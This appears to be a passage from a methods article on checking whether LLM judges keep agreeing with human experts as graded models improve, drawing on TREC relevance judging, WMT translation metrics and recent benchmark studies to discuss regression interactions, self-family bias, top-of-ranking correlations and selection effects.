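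Strata based on the judge can still be useful for other purposes. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) estimates one model's failure rate from a few human grades and many judge grades. It groups outputs by the judge's confidence, estimates the judge's error rates in each group, and weights the results by each group's share of the outputs. This reduced the mean squared error by up to about 30% compared with the strongest alternative tested. However, each group contains about the same number of outputs, so if the judge became less confident about everything, the shares would stay the same and only the meaning of "high confidence" would change. Comparing model generations requires strata whose meaning stays fixed.

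### The same separation as a regression

With two strata and two generations, a table is enough. A regression does the same job when several things change together. For the invented example, with agreement in percentage points, it gives:

agreement = 95 − 25 × close + 0 × newer − 10 × (newer × close)

Here "close" is 1 for a close pair and 0 for a wide-gap pair, and "newer" is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones. The share of close pairs doesn't appear in the equation, because the regression compares pairs with the same gap.

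The last part is an interaction term, which measures how much the effect of the generation depends on the gap. The judge does as well as before on the newer models' wide-gap pairs but ten points worse on their close pairs. Without this term, the regression would give a single estimate for both kinds of pair. With equally large samples from each generation, that estimate would be a fall of about six points, which is wrong for both.

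Real data call for more terms:

log-odds of agreement = constant + generation + item difficulty + gap + same family + (generation × gap) + model effect + item effect

The log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of verdicts that agree to verdicts that don't. Using them keeps predicted agreement between 0% and 100%. Item difficulty can be measured by the share of a fixed group of older models that failed the question, or by whether the judge could solve it. "Same family" marks outputs from models made by the same company as the judge. The model and item effects allow for some models and questions being harder to grade than others for reasons the other terms miss.

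An interaction that is visible in percentage points can disappear in log-odds. A fall in agreement from 95% to 92.4% on wide-gap pairs is as large in log-odds as a fall from 70% to 60% on close pairs. The regression would then show no interaction, although agreement fell by nearly four times as many points on close pairs. It's therefore safer to report the predicted percentages for each stratum as well as the coefficients.

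The bigger problem is that a generation usually contains only a few models. Two models can differ from the rest of their generation by chance, and collecting more outputs from them won't reveal this. Suppose that the difference in agreement between wide-gap and close pairs varies from model to model with a standard deviation of 4 points. With two models per generation, the 95% margin of error for the interaction is about 17 points, even with unlimited outputs from each model. With eight models per generation, it is about 4 points. An interaction of 10 points would therefore be clear only in the larger study.

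If experts can grade 300 outputs, taking 50 from each of six models is better than taking 150 from each of two. If only two models are available, the team should report the results for each model and not claim to have measured an effect of model generation. A regression that ignores the model effect would treat all 300 outputs as independent and give a margin of error that is much too narrow.

### Favoring the judge's own family

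If the new round contains more models from the judge's own family, any bias for or against that family will look like an effect of the newer generation. Krumdick and colleagues found that judges, on average, passed a larger share of their own wrong answers than of other models'. The difference was greatest when judges had no reference answer or used their own as the reference, and smaller when they had an expert's. *FrontierFinance* (2026), a benchmark of long financial tasks, left Claude Sonnet 4.6 out of one analysis because that model showed significant bias when judging itself.

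Other results suggest that judges don't always favor models from their own provider. *MCP-Atlas* (2026), which tests how well models use software tools, had three judges score the same 1,000 tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 came second when Gemini 3.1 Pro was the judge, but fifth when Claude Opus 4.6 was. In *Legal Research Bench* (2026), each judge agreed least with experts on models from its own provider. The paper presents this as evidence against leniency toward the judge's own family, but leniency would also lower agreement. The signed error would show whether the judges scored those models higher or lower than the experts did.

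Since the direction of this effect varies, a team should measure it for its own judge. This requires at least two judges from different families grading the same outputs. With a single judge, the "same family" models are always the same group, so the regression can't separate the judge treating those models differently from their outputs being hard for any judge to grade.

### Length and style

Newer models may write longer or more polished answers. On MT-Bench, length seems to have little effect on the verdicts of the 21 judges that Norman and colleagues tested. For every judge, the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011. The team cautions that this result covers only one judging prompt, and MT-Bench's stored answers come from 2023 models.

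Adding answer length to the regression can remove part of the effect the team wants to find. If newer models write longer answers and the judge rewards length more than experts do, length causes a real drop in agreement. A regression that holds length constant would then show a smaller effect of model generation, or none. The team should run the regression both with and without length. The version without length shows how much agreement has changed, and the difference between the two suggests how much of that change comes from length.

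### New task sets

Teams often introduce harder tasks along with newer models because the old tasks have become too easy. If the older models have only done the old tasks and the newer models only the new ones, no regression can separate the effects of the two changes. Running some older models on the new tasks solves this. Suppose agreement between the judge and the experts is 85% for an older model on the old tasks and 72% for a newer model on the new ones. If agreement for the older model on the new tasks is 75%, 10 of the 13 points come from the tasks and 3 from the model. Older models eventually become unavailable, so it's best to run them when the new tasks first appear.

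New task sets may also come with new rubrics or reference answers, which change agreement by themselves. In *FrontierFinance*, a detailed rubric raised the correlation between judge and expert scores from 0.20 to 0.62. Krumdick and colleagues found a wrong answer or faulty reasoning in 15 of the 40 reference answers that GPT-4 had written for MT-Bench's maths and reasoning questions. Replacing the faulty references between rounds could raise agreement without any change in the judge or the graded models.

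Recomputing agreement without a few easy questions shows whether they inflate the overall figure. When *Legal Research Bench* removed four questions on which nearly all answers had received the same grade, GPT-5.4's kappa fell only from 0.715 to 0.705.

Missing verdicts can unintentionally change the task set. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) used four judges to grade the work of AI agents, models that carry out tasks in many steps. On the software tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 stopped returning verdicts after 7,653 of 8,750 outputs, and the team did not replace it. The main analysis uses the other three judges on the 8,743 outputs that all three graded. Claude appears only in a separate comparison on matching outputs. Without this matching, a difference between Claude and the other judges could have come from the outputs that Claude never graded.

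## Examining disagreement at the top of the ranking

Claims of progress are usually about the best few models, for example that a new model has overtaken last year's leader. Agreement across a whole leaderboard is weak evidence for such claims, especially if many of the models are weak. Suppose a judge orders the ten best models at random but makes no other mistakes. If the leaderboard also contains ten weaker models, Kendall's tau between the judge's ranking and the experts' averages 0.76. With 40 weaker models, it averages 0.96. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (Balog, Metzler and Qin, 2025) makes the same point about search engine tests, where adding systems of varied quality can raise the correlation even if the judge can't tell the leaders apart.

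### A dispute about search systems

The best-documented case comes from the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a yearly evaluation of search systems organized by the US standards agency NIST. In 2024, 19 teams entered 77 systems in a task to find the 100 best passages for each of 301 queries. The judge was UMBRELA, a tool that prompts GPT-4o to grade how well a passage answers a query, from 0 to 3. NIST's assessors graded the passages for 27 of the queries entirely by hand. Each system got one nDCG@20 score from UMBRELA's grades and another from the assessors' grades. This score is higher when the best passages come early in the system's first 20.

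*A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models* (Upadhyay, Campos and colleagues, 2024) reports a tau of 0.89 between the human and automatic rankings. The team concluded that the judge's grades can replace manual ones for measuring each system's overall performance. The high tau depends on averaging over queries, since tau on single queries averaged only 0.55. On other queries, assessors saw only the passages the judge had not rejected, in some cases with the judge's grades. This help did not bring the two rankings visibly closer, so the team saw no clear benefit from the extra human work.

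Clarke and Dietz (2024), in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*, recomputed tau for the systems that the human assessors had scored highest. Tau was about 0.85 for the top 60 systems, 0.51 for the top 20 and 0.56 for the top 15. Among the top 20, the judge and the assessors disagreed on the order of about 47 of the 190 pairs. The top 20 therefore account for about 30% of the disagreements in the table, though they make up only 7% of its pairs.

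The assessors ranked the judge's top system fifth, and the judge ranked the assessors' top system sixth. The judge ranked another system fifth, but the assessors ranked it 28th. Clarke's team had built that system to exploit the judge by using GPT-4o to grade and compare passages before ranking them.

Some of the disagreement is probably noise. Clarke and Dietz acknowledge that assessors graded only 27 queries by hand and that the results have no error bars. When Upadhyay and colleagues drew random subsets of these queries, tau over the whole table averaged 0.77 with nine queries and 0.81 with 18, so more queries might also improve agreement at the top. No second group of assessors graded the same queries, so nobody knows how well two human rankings of the top 20 would agree. A tau of 0.51 is therefore not enough to tell whether the judge orders the best systems worse than another person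 would, and a tau of 0.89 doesn't establish that it can order them.

### Recomputing agreement for the leaders

To examine the top of its own ranking, a team can calculate tau for all models, then for the top 20, 15, 10 and 5. The number of pairs shrinks quickly, so each figure needs a comparison with chance:

| Models compared | Pairs | Change in tau when one more pair swaps | Approximate 95% range of tau for a random order |
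|---|---|---|---|
| Top 20 | 190 | 0.01 | −0.32 to 0.32 |
| Top 15 | 105 | 0.02 | −0.38 to 0.38 |
| Top 10 | 45 | 0.04 | −0.49 to 0.49 |
| Top 5 | 10 | 0.20 | −0.80 to 0.80 |

The 0.51 for the top 20 at TREC is well above what guessing would produce, so the judge could still order them to some extent. For the top five, guessing could produce almost any value.

A bootstrap interval shows how much tau depends on the choice of tasks. The team draws a random sample of tasks with replacement, equal in size to the original set, and recomputes both rankings and their tau. After 1,000 samples, the middle 95% of the tau values form the interval. Each sample must use the same tasks for the judge and the experts. The set of top models should stay fixed across samples, or the interval will also reflect changes in which models count as the top.

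In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) used this method on 4,000 comparisons of nine chatbots. Users of the website Chatbot Arena had voted on each comparison, so the reference was lay opinion. Across five current judges, tau ranged from 0.17 to 0.89, with a median of 0.67 and an interval from 0.56 to 0.72. The interval extends further below the median than above it, probably because redrawing the tasks adds noise to the rankings, which tends to lower tau.

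Han and Kim also simulated judges that disagreed with the voters as often as the real ones did, but at random. All five real values of tau fell within the range of the simulated ones, so with nine systems, tau alone can't distinguish random mistakes from a bias towards particular systems. A comparison by company showed that GPT-6 Luna, the judge with a tau of 0.17, favored Anthropic's models much more than the voters did, and that all five judges rated the models from Mistral and Alibaba lower than the voters did.

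The same kind of simulation can test whether a judge is worse at the top of the ranking than elsewhere. If random mistakes at the judge's usual rate produce an equally low tau among the top models, the closeness of those models is enough to explain the low tau. If the judge's actual tau is clearly lower than the simulated one, the judge is making extra mistakes on the strongest models, or mistakes that consistently favor some of them.

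### Whose top?

The top can mean the models the experts rank highest or those the judge ranks highest. Suppose experts rank eight models from A (best) to H (worst), and the judge gives the same order except that it moves G from seventh place to second.

| Models compared | Experts' order | Judge's order | Tau |
|---|---|---|---|
| All eight | A B C D E F G H | A G B C D E F H | 0.64 |
| Experts' top four | A B C D | A B C D | 1.00 |
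| Judge's top four | A B C G | A G B C | 0.33 |

The experts' top four excludes the overrated model, so the judge's agreement with the experts looks perfect on those four. If the judge had instead moved B down to seventh place, agreement would look perfect on the judge's own top four, but tau would be 0.33 on the experts' top four. Clarke and Dietz chose the top systems by human score, so the system that the judge ranked fifth and the assessors ranked 28th does not affect their figure of 0.51.

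A team should report how well the judge agrees with the experts on both the experts' top models and the judge's own. The first comparison shows whether the judge can order the models that really are best, and the second shows whether the models it ranks near the top belong there. Readers of a public leaderboard with no expert grades see only the judge's top models, so overrated models are the more immediate danger for them.

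### Why the highest scores are too high

Even a judge that is unbiased on average overrates the outputs to which it gives the highest scores. A high score can come from high quality or from an error in the output's favor, and the highest scores usually contain some of both. If error is random and both quality and error follow a bell curve, then:

expected quality above average = (variance of quality / variance of judge scores) × judge's score above average

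Suppose that half the variance of the judge's scores is error and the average score is 70. Outputs that the judge scores at 90 then have an average true quality of 80. Experts who re-grade only these outputs will find the judge's scores ten points too high on average, although its scores are not too high on average over the whole set.

The effect also occurs when a team selects outputs by expert grade. If the expert grades contain as much error as the judge's, outputs that experts grade at 90 will get about 80 from the judge. Using the same data from an unbiased judge, a team that picks outputs by judge score could therefore conclude that the judge is lenient at the top, while a team that picks by expert grade could conclude that it is harsh.

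The team can separate this effect from a real failure at the top by plotting expert scores against judge scores for the random core of the round and fitting a straight line, which already includes the expected shrinkage. Suppose the line predicts an expert score of 80 for outputs that the judge scores at 90. An actual expert average of 79 is close to that prediction, but an average of 70 means that the judge overrates these outputs by ten points more than selection explains.

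Selection also inflates the score of whichever model comes first. If 20 models are equally good and the error in each model's average has a standard deviation of 2 points, the leader's score will be about 3.7 points too high on average, compared with about 2.3 points for five models. Running the judge again won't correct a consistent bias, so experts need to grade fresh outputs from the leading model before anyone announces the size of its lead.

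### Correlations that give the top more weight

A cutoff such as the top ten treats tenth place as important and eleventh as irrelevant. Top-weighted correlations use the whole ranking but penalize mistakes near the top more heavily. One of them, tau-AP, goes down the judge's ranking from second place. At each position, it takes the share of the models above that the experts also rank higher than the model at that position:

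tau-AP = 2 × (average of these shares) − 1

In the example with model G, tau-AP is 0.59, a little below the ordinary tau of 0.64. Another judge might get the first four models right and order the last four as H, G, E, F. This order also reverses five pairs, so tau is again 0.64, but tau-AP is 0.77 because the mistakes are at the bottom of the ranking.

Rank-biased overlap compares the two rankings' first places, then their first two places, their first three and so on, and gives each longer list less weight. A setting called p controls how fast the weights fall. At p = 0.7, swapping only the first two models reduces the overlap from 1 to 0.70.

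Otero, Parapar and Barreiro (2025), in *Limitations of Automatic Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models*, applied these measures to five earlier TREC tracks with 35 to 100 submitted systems each. The judge's grades came from GPT-4. These are the results when nDCG determines the systems' scores:

| Track | Tau | Tau-AP | Rank-biased overlap (p = 0.7) | False positives, all queries | False positives, equal numbers of queries |
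|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.93 | 67% | 42% |
| 2020 | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.54 | 54% | 37% |
| 2021 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.97 | 72% | 36% |
| 2022 | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.58 | 74% | 45% |
| 2023 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.69 | 94% | 67% |

Tau-AP is lower than tau every year, but only by 0.01 to 0.08. The overlap at the top of the ranking varies far more. The first few places nearly match in 2019 and 2021, while the 2023 value is about what swapping only the first two systems would produce. The judge does worse when systems are scored by average precision, another measure of search quality, with rank-biased overlap ranging from 0.11 to 0.52. Otero and colleagues conclude that the judge treats top systems unfairly, but their figures support this more clearly for average precision than for nDCG.

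In every track, at least one system still moved five or more places in the ranking, and the largest shifts exceeded 40 places. In the 2020 track, only 13 of 59 systems kept their rank under nDCG.

The last two columns of the table are about claims that one system beats another. Otero and colleagues tested each pair of systems for a significant difference, once with the human grades and once with the judge's. A false positive is a pair that differs significantly only with the judge's grades, and the percentages are shares of all pairs that don't differ significantly with the human grades. The judge had graded many more queries than the human assessors, which makes small differences easier to detect. With equal numbers of queries, the false positives fell but remained common.

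The term "false positive" assumes that the human result is correct, but a test on 43 to 82 human-graded queries can miss real differences, so some of these pairs may differ after all. The assessors and the judge also graded different queries, and two human panels grading different queries would disagree to some extent too. Without a comparison between two such panels, the figures can't show how much of the disagreement comes from the judge.

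Balog and colleagues found a different failure in controlled experiments on the 2019 and 2020 tracks. Their judges had limited ability to detect small differences between systems that were statistically significant in the human grades. The judges also favored search systems that use a language model to order the results. A judge can report a false difference between two systems and miss a real one between two others, so teams should count both kinds of mistake when they check claims about the leaders.

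### What translation metrics show

Researchers in machine translation saw a similar pattern before language-model judges became common. Their automatic metrics mostly compare a translation with one written by a person. At the 2019 Conference on Machine Translation, the correlation between metrics and human scores fell towards zero or below for seven of 18 language pairs when the organizers compared only the best four systems.

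Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2020), in *Tangled up in BLEU*, doubted that high quality was the cause of the disagreement. They sorted the systems by human score and calculated the correlation between metric and human scores for every group of four or eight neighbors. Correlations were unstable in small groups at all levels of quality. For German to English, two metrics correlated perfectly with human scores on the systems ranked second to fifth, but moving the group up one place, to the top four, changed the correlation to −1.

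A judge may agree less with human experts on the top few models only because those models are close in quality. Agreement could then fall in any small group of similar systems, and the judge would have no special weakness at the top. A team can check this by computing Kendall's tau between the judge's and the experts' rankings for each group of eight neighboring models. If tau is 0.4 for the best eight and around 0.4 for the other groups, the low agreement at the top is probably due to the models' similar quality.

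Mathur and colleagues considered outliers a more serious problem. A system that is much worse than all the others can create a high Pearson's correlation by itself. For English to German, the metric YiSi-2 had a correlation of 0.92 with human scores across 22 systems. Without two outliers, the correlation was −0.01. They identify outliers as follows:

robust score = (expert score − median expert score) / (1.483 × median distance from the median)

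They remove a system if this score is above 2.5 or below −2.5. If seven models have expert scores of 80, 78, 77, 75, 74, 72 and 40, the median is 75 and the median distance from it is 3, so the last model has a robust score of −7.9. The usual method, which divides the distance from the mean by the standard deviation, gives only −2.2 and would keep the model, because the outlier lowers the mean and raises the standard deviation.

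The team should identify outlier models using only the expert scores. A model that looks unusual because the judge and the experts disagree about it is evidence against the judge, and removing it would hide the failure. For the same reason, the team should report the correlation with and without outliers. In Gujarati to English translation, most metrics scored one poor system too high, and removing it raised BLEU's correlation from 0.83 to 0.97.

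Tau is less sensitive to a single extreme model, since one model among 22 appears in only 21 of the 231 pairs. Several weak models can still raise it a lot, as the example with 40 weaker models shows.

Looking at individual translations avoids the problem of having only a few systems. In *Can Automatic Metrics Assess High-Quality Translations?*, Agrawal, Farinhas and colleagues (2024) used translations in which trained linguists had marked every error. They measured how well metrics ranked different translations of the same text, first using all translations and then using only texts whose translations were all free of major errors. With equal sample sizes, correlations for English to German fell for every metric. The correlation for GEMBA-MQM, a judge that uses GPT-4, fell from 0.46 to 0.37, and the correlation for the older metric COMET fell from 0.46 to 0.20.

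Agrawal and colleagues suggest that the narrower range of quality is a likely reason for this fall, which sample size can't explain. They therefore tested whether metrics could recognize flawless translations, a yes-or-no decision that doesn't require ranking translations of similar quality. Nine of 15 metrics didn't give flawless translations a top score. GEMBA-MQM had the best balance of recognizing flawless translations and not mistaking flawed ones for flawless, but it often gave perfect scores to GPT-4 translations in which people had found errors. This is direct evidence that a judge can pass flawed work near the top of the scale, though it comes from a model that is now several generations old.

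However, Mathur and colleagues cite 2019 work by Fomicheva and Specia, who found that metrics were better at distinguishing among good translations of single sentences than among bad ones.

### When the graded systems contain the judge

A developer who knows that a judge recognizes relevant passages well has a legitimate reason to build it into a search system. Clarke and Dietz simulated what would happen if everyone did this. They used UMBRELA's grades to reorder the results of every system from the 2024 track, then scored the reordered results with the same grades and with the human ones.

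The systems generally scored better on the human grades after the reordering. But tau between the judge's ranking and the human one fell to 0.63 for the top 60 systems, 0.44 for the top 20 and 0.38 for the top 10. It was −0.40 for the top five, so seven of the ten pairs were in opposite order. Twelve systems scored above 0.95 out of 1 on the judge's grades but between 0.68 and 0.72 on the human grades.

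The tau value for the top five is well within the range that random guessing would produce, so it doesn't show that the judge ranks the leaders backwards. The simulation is also extreme, because each system had access to the exact grades that later determined its score. Reordering every system by the same grades makes the systems more alike, which lowers tau for any judge. The inflated scores are stronger evidence, because similarity among the systems can't explain a gap of more than 0.2 between the two sets of grades.

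Soboroff (2024), in *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments*, explains why LLM judgments penalize the best systems most. No system can score higher than the answer key, so the test can't measure performance better than that of whoever wrote the key. If the judge is right about 90% of passages, a system that copies its decisions scores 100%, while one that is right about every passage scores 90%, because it loses points wherever it corrects the judge's errors. Soboroff also co-authored the study by Upadhyay and colleagues, so opinions differ even among people who worked on the same data.

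In *LLM-Judge-as-a-System*, Dietz argues that a judge's validation can become outdated. Researchers validate the judge on systems that mostly don't contain it. A good result encourages developers to use the judge to order results or select training data, so the next systems differ from those in the validation. Dietz also predicts that a judge will no longer be able to separate the best systems once they all satisfy everything it can check, even if they contain no judge. The paper proposes testing this prediction by measuring how well judges distinguish good systems from the best ones. In the meantime, Dietz recommends collecting fresh human grades on current systems in every evaluation cycle. A team that re-grades outputs should also record which graded systems use the judge or a close relative, to analyze them separately.

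### Reading the disagreements

Correlations can show that the judge and the experts disagree about the leaders, but not who is right. To find out, someone has to read the outputs. If the judge prefers model A and the experts prefer model B, the team can calculate for each task:

contribution = (judge's score for A − judge's score for B) − (experts' score for A − experts' score for B)

The average of these contributions is the difference between A's lead according to the judge and its lead according to the experts. The team can look for patterns in the tasks with the largest contributions, but it should count causes using all disagreements or a random sample of them, because extreme disagreements contain an unusual number of serious mistakes by either the judge or the experts.

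The adjudicator should be an expert who has not already graded the output. Mixing in some outputs on which the judge and the experts agreed keeps the adjudicator from assuming that someone made a mistake, and may reveal errors that both sides missed. The adjudicator grades each output before seeing either verdict, then sees both without learning which came from the judge. Since a judge's writing is easy to recognize, a colleague can reduce both sets of reasons to short claims, such as "the deadline in paragraph two is wrong".

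Examples from Upadhyay and colleagues show why the adjudicator shouldn't assume that the expert is right. One query asked why cancer rates are higher on the east coast, and an assessor gave the top grade to a passage about people of Eastern European heritage. The judge rejected it, and the research team sided with the judge. Another passage described the Roman general Marius through clues, without naming him. The judge identified him correctly, but the assessor marked the passage as irrelevant. For a query about disposing of electronic devices, the judge and assessor disagreed about a passage on batteries and light bulbs, whose grade depends on what counts as an electronic device. The judge also made mistakes, such as apparently failing to recognize that a passage was relevant to a query about goth rock. The team picked these cases as illustrations, so they don't show how common each kind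 is.

Asking other judges to settle the disagreements is unreliable, because different judges often disagree with people on the same items. In Han and Kim's study, three judges from different companies all contradicted the voter in 15.8% of the comparisons in which none of them declared a tie. If the judges had disagreed with the voter independently of one another, the figure would have been 3.5%. One vote per comparison isn't enough to tell whether the judges share a bias or the voter made an unusual choice.

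After adjudication, two people independently assign each disagreement to a cause:

| Cause | How to recognize it | What it suggests changing |
|---|---|---|
| Judge missed an error | The adjudicator confirms a flaw that the judge passed | The judge's ability to check, for example with a reference answer |
| Judge rejected a valid answer | The answer is correct but unfamiliar to the judge or differs from its reference | The reference answers, or the judge model |
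| Style | The judge's verdict changes when someone rewrites the answer with the same content | The judging prompt |
| Expert error | The expert withdraws the grade after seeing the evidence | The stored grade, and perhaps the time that experts get |
| Real ambiguity | Further experts remain divided after discussion | The criteria, or the rule for ties |

The causes of disagreement need to be counted separately for each model, because the judge's errors change the ranking only when they affect the models unequally. In an invented example, two models each answer 100 questions. The judge passes 92 answers from model A and 88 from model B, while the experts accept 86 and 90, so the judge reverses the experts' ranking.

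| Cause of disagreement | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Judge missed an error | 6 | 1 |
| Judge rejected a valid answer | 1 | 4 |
| Style | 1 | 0 |
| Expert error | 3 | 2 |
| Real ambiguity | 1 | 1 |

If the judge caught all the errors it missed, it would pass 86 answers from A and 87 from B, which puts B ahead, as the experts do. If it only stopped rejecting valid answers, it would pass 93 from A and 92 from B, and A would stay ahead. Missed errors are therefore the first problem to fix, although fixing both would bring B's lead closer to its true size.

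With only 20 disagreements, these counts are rough. Even with 50, an estimate that one cause accounts for 40% of them has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. That is precise enough to identify a dominant cause, but not to rank two causes of similar size.

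## What published studies show as graded models improve

The best way to test whether a judge still agrees with experts as models improve would be to keep the judge, the tasks and the grading instructions the same, and have experts grade outputs from each new generation of models. If the judge's agreement with the experts fell while the experts still agreed with one another, the new outputs would be the likely cause. Such a test takes years and a lot of expert time, and the provider may retire the judge model before the test ends.

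Comparing weak and strong models at a single date is quicker, and it keeps the judge and the experts the same for all outputs. But a weak model from 2026 is a poor substitute for a strong one from 2023. It may have learned its style from stronger models, so its mistakes may look different.

Separate validations from different years are the weakest evidence, because almost everything differs between them. *PRBench* reported a kappa of 0.603 in 2025, and two 2026 studies of other professions reported weighted kappas of 0.60 and 0.94. Depending on which 2026 study we use, judges' agreement with experts appears either unchanged since 2025 or much higher.

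### Machine translation since 2019

The longest record comes from WMT, the yearly Conference on Machine Translation. Research groups enter translation systems, people grade the translations, and other groups enter automatic metrics to score the same translations. The oldest metric still in common use, BLEU, counts the word sequences that a translation shares with one written by a person. BLEU is far simpler than a language-model judge, but it has hardly changed since 2002, so it is useful for studying what happens when only the graded systems improve.

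In *Results of the WMT19 Metrics Shared Task*, Ma, Wei and colleagues (2019) compared metrics with human scores for 233 translation systems. Across the 15 language pairs that included English, BLEU's correlation with the human scores ranged from 0.74 to 0.99. The correlation for YiSi-1, which uses a neural network to compare the meaning of a translation with that of a human translation, never fell below 0.90. These figures cover all the systems in each pair. Mathur and colleagues showed that correlations among the best few systems were much less stable. Ma, Wei and colleagues point out that people also struggle to rank systems of nearly equal quality.

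In *To Ship or Not to Ship*, Kocmi, Federmann and colleagues (2021) averaged each year's correlations over all language pairs, giving more weight to pairs with more systems. The table shows the averages for BLEU and CharacTER, a metric that counts the character edits needed to turn a machine translation into the human one.

| WMT edition | BLEU | CharacTER |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 0.845 | – |
| 2014 | 0.910 | – |
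| 2015 | 0.841 | – |
| 2016 | 0.873 | 0.938 |
| 2017 | 0.910 | 0.932 |
| 2018 | 0.955 | 0.964 |
| 2019 | 0.906 | 0.942 |
| 2020 | 0.837 | 0.873 |
| 2020, without outlier systems | 0.740 | 0.735 |

Translation systems improved greatly over these years, but BLEU's correlation did not fall steadily. It was highest in 2018 and then dropped by 0.12 in two years. That drop is not clear evidence that BLEU lost track of human judgment, because Kocmi and colleagues warn that the figures are comparable only within a year. The correlation also depends on which systems are included. Removing 16 outlier systems from the 2020 data lowers it by 0.10 (last two rows), more than it ever changed from one year to the next.

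Comparing two metrics within each year avoids part of this problem, because both score the same systems. CharacTER's lead over BLEU was 0.065 in 2016, 0.009 in 2018 and 0.036 in 2020, so the gap did not steadily widen. Both metrics could still have become worse.

The organizers also changed the tests in 2019. Graders for eight language pairs saw the original text, whereas graders in earlier years had compared the systems' output with a human translation. Until 2018, half of the test texts had originally been written in the language the systems translated into, but in 2019 nearly all were originally written in the language they translated from.

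Software can also affect a metric's measured correlation with human scores. For English to Czech in 2019, BLEU had a correlation of 0.897 in one implementation and 0.994 in another. In 2020, the neural metric COMET failed to score the output of one English-to-Chinese system properly. Its average correlation was 0.853 with that language pair included and 0.908 without it. Someone who saw only the lower figure might have concluded that COMET couldn't evaluate the new systems well.

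The human grades may also be inaccurate. Kocmi and colleagues cite a later study that used a detailed list of error types to re-grade translations from 2020 in two language directions. It raised the concern that the crowd workers who usually graded translations into English preferred literal translations and graded less accurately than some of the metrics. If so, a metric could agree less with the human grades as it improved.

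### Three years with the same graders

Kocmi and his colleagues at Microsoft also had more consistent data of their own. From mid-2018 to early 2021, one pool of paid bilingual graders used the same instructions to score 2.3 million translated sentences from 4,380 systems on a scale of 0 to 100. The team checked how often each metric gave the higher score to the system that the graders had scored higher.

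| Pairs of systems | Number of pairs | COMET correct | BLEU correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 3,344 | 83.4% | 74.6% |
| Human scores differ significantly | 1,717 | 96.5% | 88.2% |
| Human scores don't differ significantly | 1,627 | about 70% | about 60% |

The last row, calculated from the other two, shows how a harder mix of pairs would lower COMET's overall accuracy. About half of these pairs had a clear winner. If only a fifth did, COMET would be right on about 75% of all pairs instead of 83%, even if its accuracy on each kind of pair stayed the same.

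The type of text also made a large difference. On 78 clear pairs from parliamentary discussions, BLEU was right 61.5% of the time and COMET 93.6%. The comparison with the 88.2% above is rough because the sets contain different systems. Still, a team that introduced a new type of text and new models together could easily blame the models for a drop like this.

These data are close to ideal for this test because the same graders followed the same instructions for almost three years. But the main results combine all the years, so they don't show whether BLEU or COMET became less accurate as the systems improved. The team published the human grades and metric scores, so it might be possible to compare the years.

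The team also found that a metric can look much more accurate than it is when it has helped select the models being compared. Microsoft used BLEU to guide development and normally sent a new model to human graders only if its BLEU score had improved. On 161 clear comparisons between two Microsoft models, BLEU agreed with the graders 99.4% of the time and COMET 98.1%. On 246 clear comparisons between a Microsoft model and another company's system, BLEU agreed only 90.7% of the time, while COMET agreed 98.4% of the time.

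The likely reason is that the graders never saw the models that were wrongly rejected because of their BLEU scores. Another possible explanation, from Kocmi and colleagues, is that models with clear BLEU gains are easy for any metric to tell apart. Nearly all the metrics did well on the internal comparisons. To settle the question, graders would have to score the rejected models.

The same thing can happen with language-model judges. Suppose a company trains ten versions of a model, releases the one its judge scores highest, and has experts grade only the released versions. The experts can see if the judge overrates a release, but they never see any better versions that it scored lower. The judge's record could stay excellent over several generations while the company keeps discarding good models.

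### When language models became the translators

Language models later began to compete with systems built only for translation. In *Are LLMs Breaking MT Metrics?*, Freitag, Mathur and colleagues (2024) tested metrics on translations from English to German, English to Spanish and Japanese to Chinese. Neural metrics trained on human grades still performed well on translations by language models, as they had the year before. This is good evidence that agreement doesn't have to fall when a new kind of model appears, although it covers only three language pairs.

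*Has Machine Translation Evaluation Achieved Human Parity?* (2025) also reports a favorable result. It ranks human graders and metrics together on data from several WMT editions, and the results suggest that metrics may now match human graders. But this depends on how good the human graders are. An earlier comparison included only one set of human grades, which were too poor to use for comparison.

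The 2025 results are more mixed. Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, tested 48 metrics and judges on 16 language pairs, with about 20 translation systems per pair. Graders marked the errors in each translation, and for 14 of the pairs they also scored each one from 0% ("broken") to 100% ("perfect"). Strong language-model judges did best at deciding which of two systems was better.

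On individual translations, however, YiSi-1, BERTScore and chrF, three older metrics, ranked highest, ahead of the trained metrics that had led in recent years. All three compare the translation with a human one, and chrF simply counts shared character sequences. Lavie and colleagues call this result surprising and say it needs more analysis.

The older metrics' return to the top doesn't mean that their agreement with people improved. The newer metrics may simply have lost more. There are at least three possible reasons for the change, and the published ranking can't separate them:

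- The texts were harder. The organizers used software to pick difficult passages, and the texts were longer and came from more varied sources than before.
- The choice of texts may have favored older metrics. People graded only the half of the texts that the systems had translated most differently, and the organizers measured this difference with chrF. Translations that share few character sequences with one another are probably easier for chrF to tell apart.
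- Developers may have tuned their systems to the newer metrics. Some systems produce several translations and use a metric to pick the best. Koehn, Lakougna and colleagues (2025) warn that WMT's preliminary automatic ranking may favor such systems, and that the official ranking will therefore rely on human grades.

Tuning is the most worrying of these for anyone who uses a judge, because it would get worse as more developers adopted the same judge. It would also affect a popular new metric more than an old one that developers no longer optimize for. The 2025 result fits this pattern, but the harder texts could also explain it.

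Judges and metrics also had trouble finding the exact words that were wrong and deciding how serious each error was, and people did this significantly better. In separate tests on difficult cases, some metrics gave credit to fluent text that had little to do with the original.

### Closer agreement on stronger outputs

The TREC results showed lower agreement among the best search engines, and *JudgeBench* showed lower agreement on a stronger model's answers to hard questions. The air-traffic-control study by Ghazanfari and colleagues seems to show the opposite. Their expert gave higher scores than the judge, GPT-5.5, but the difference was smallest on the outputs that the judge rated as good.

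| Judge's overall score | Outputs | Expert's average minus judge's average |
|---|---|---|
| 4–5 | 90 | +0.40 |
| About 3 | 45 | +0.91 |
| 1–2 | 45 | +1.44 |

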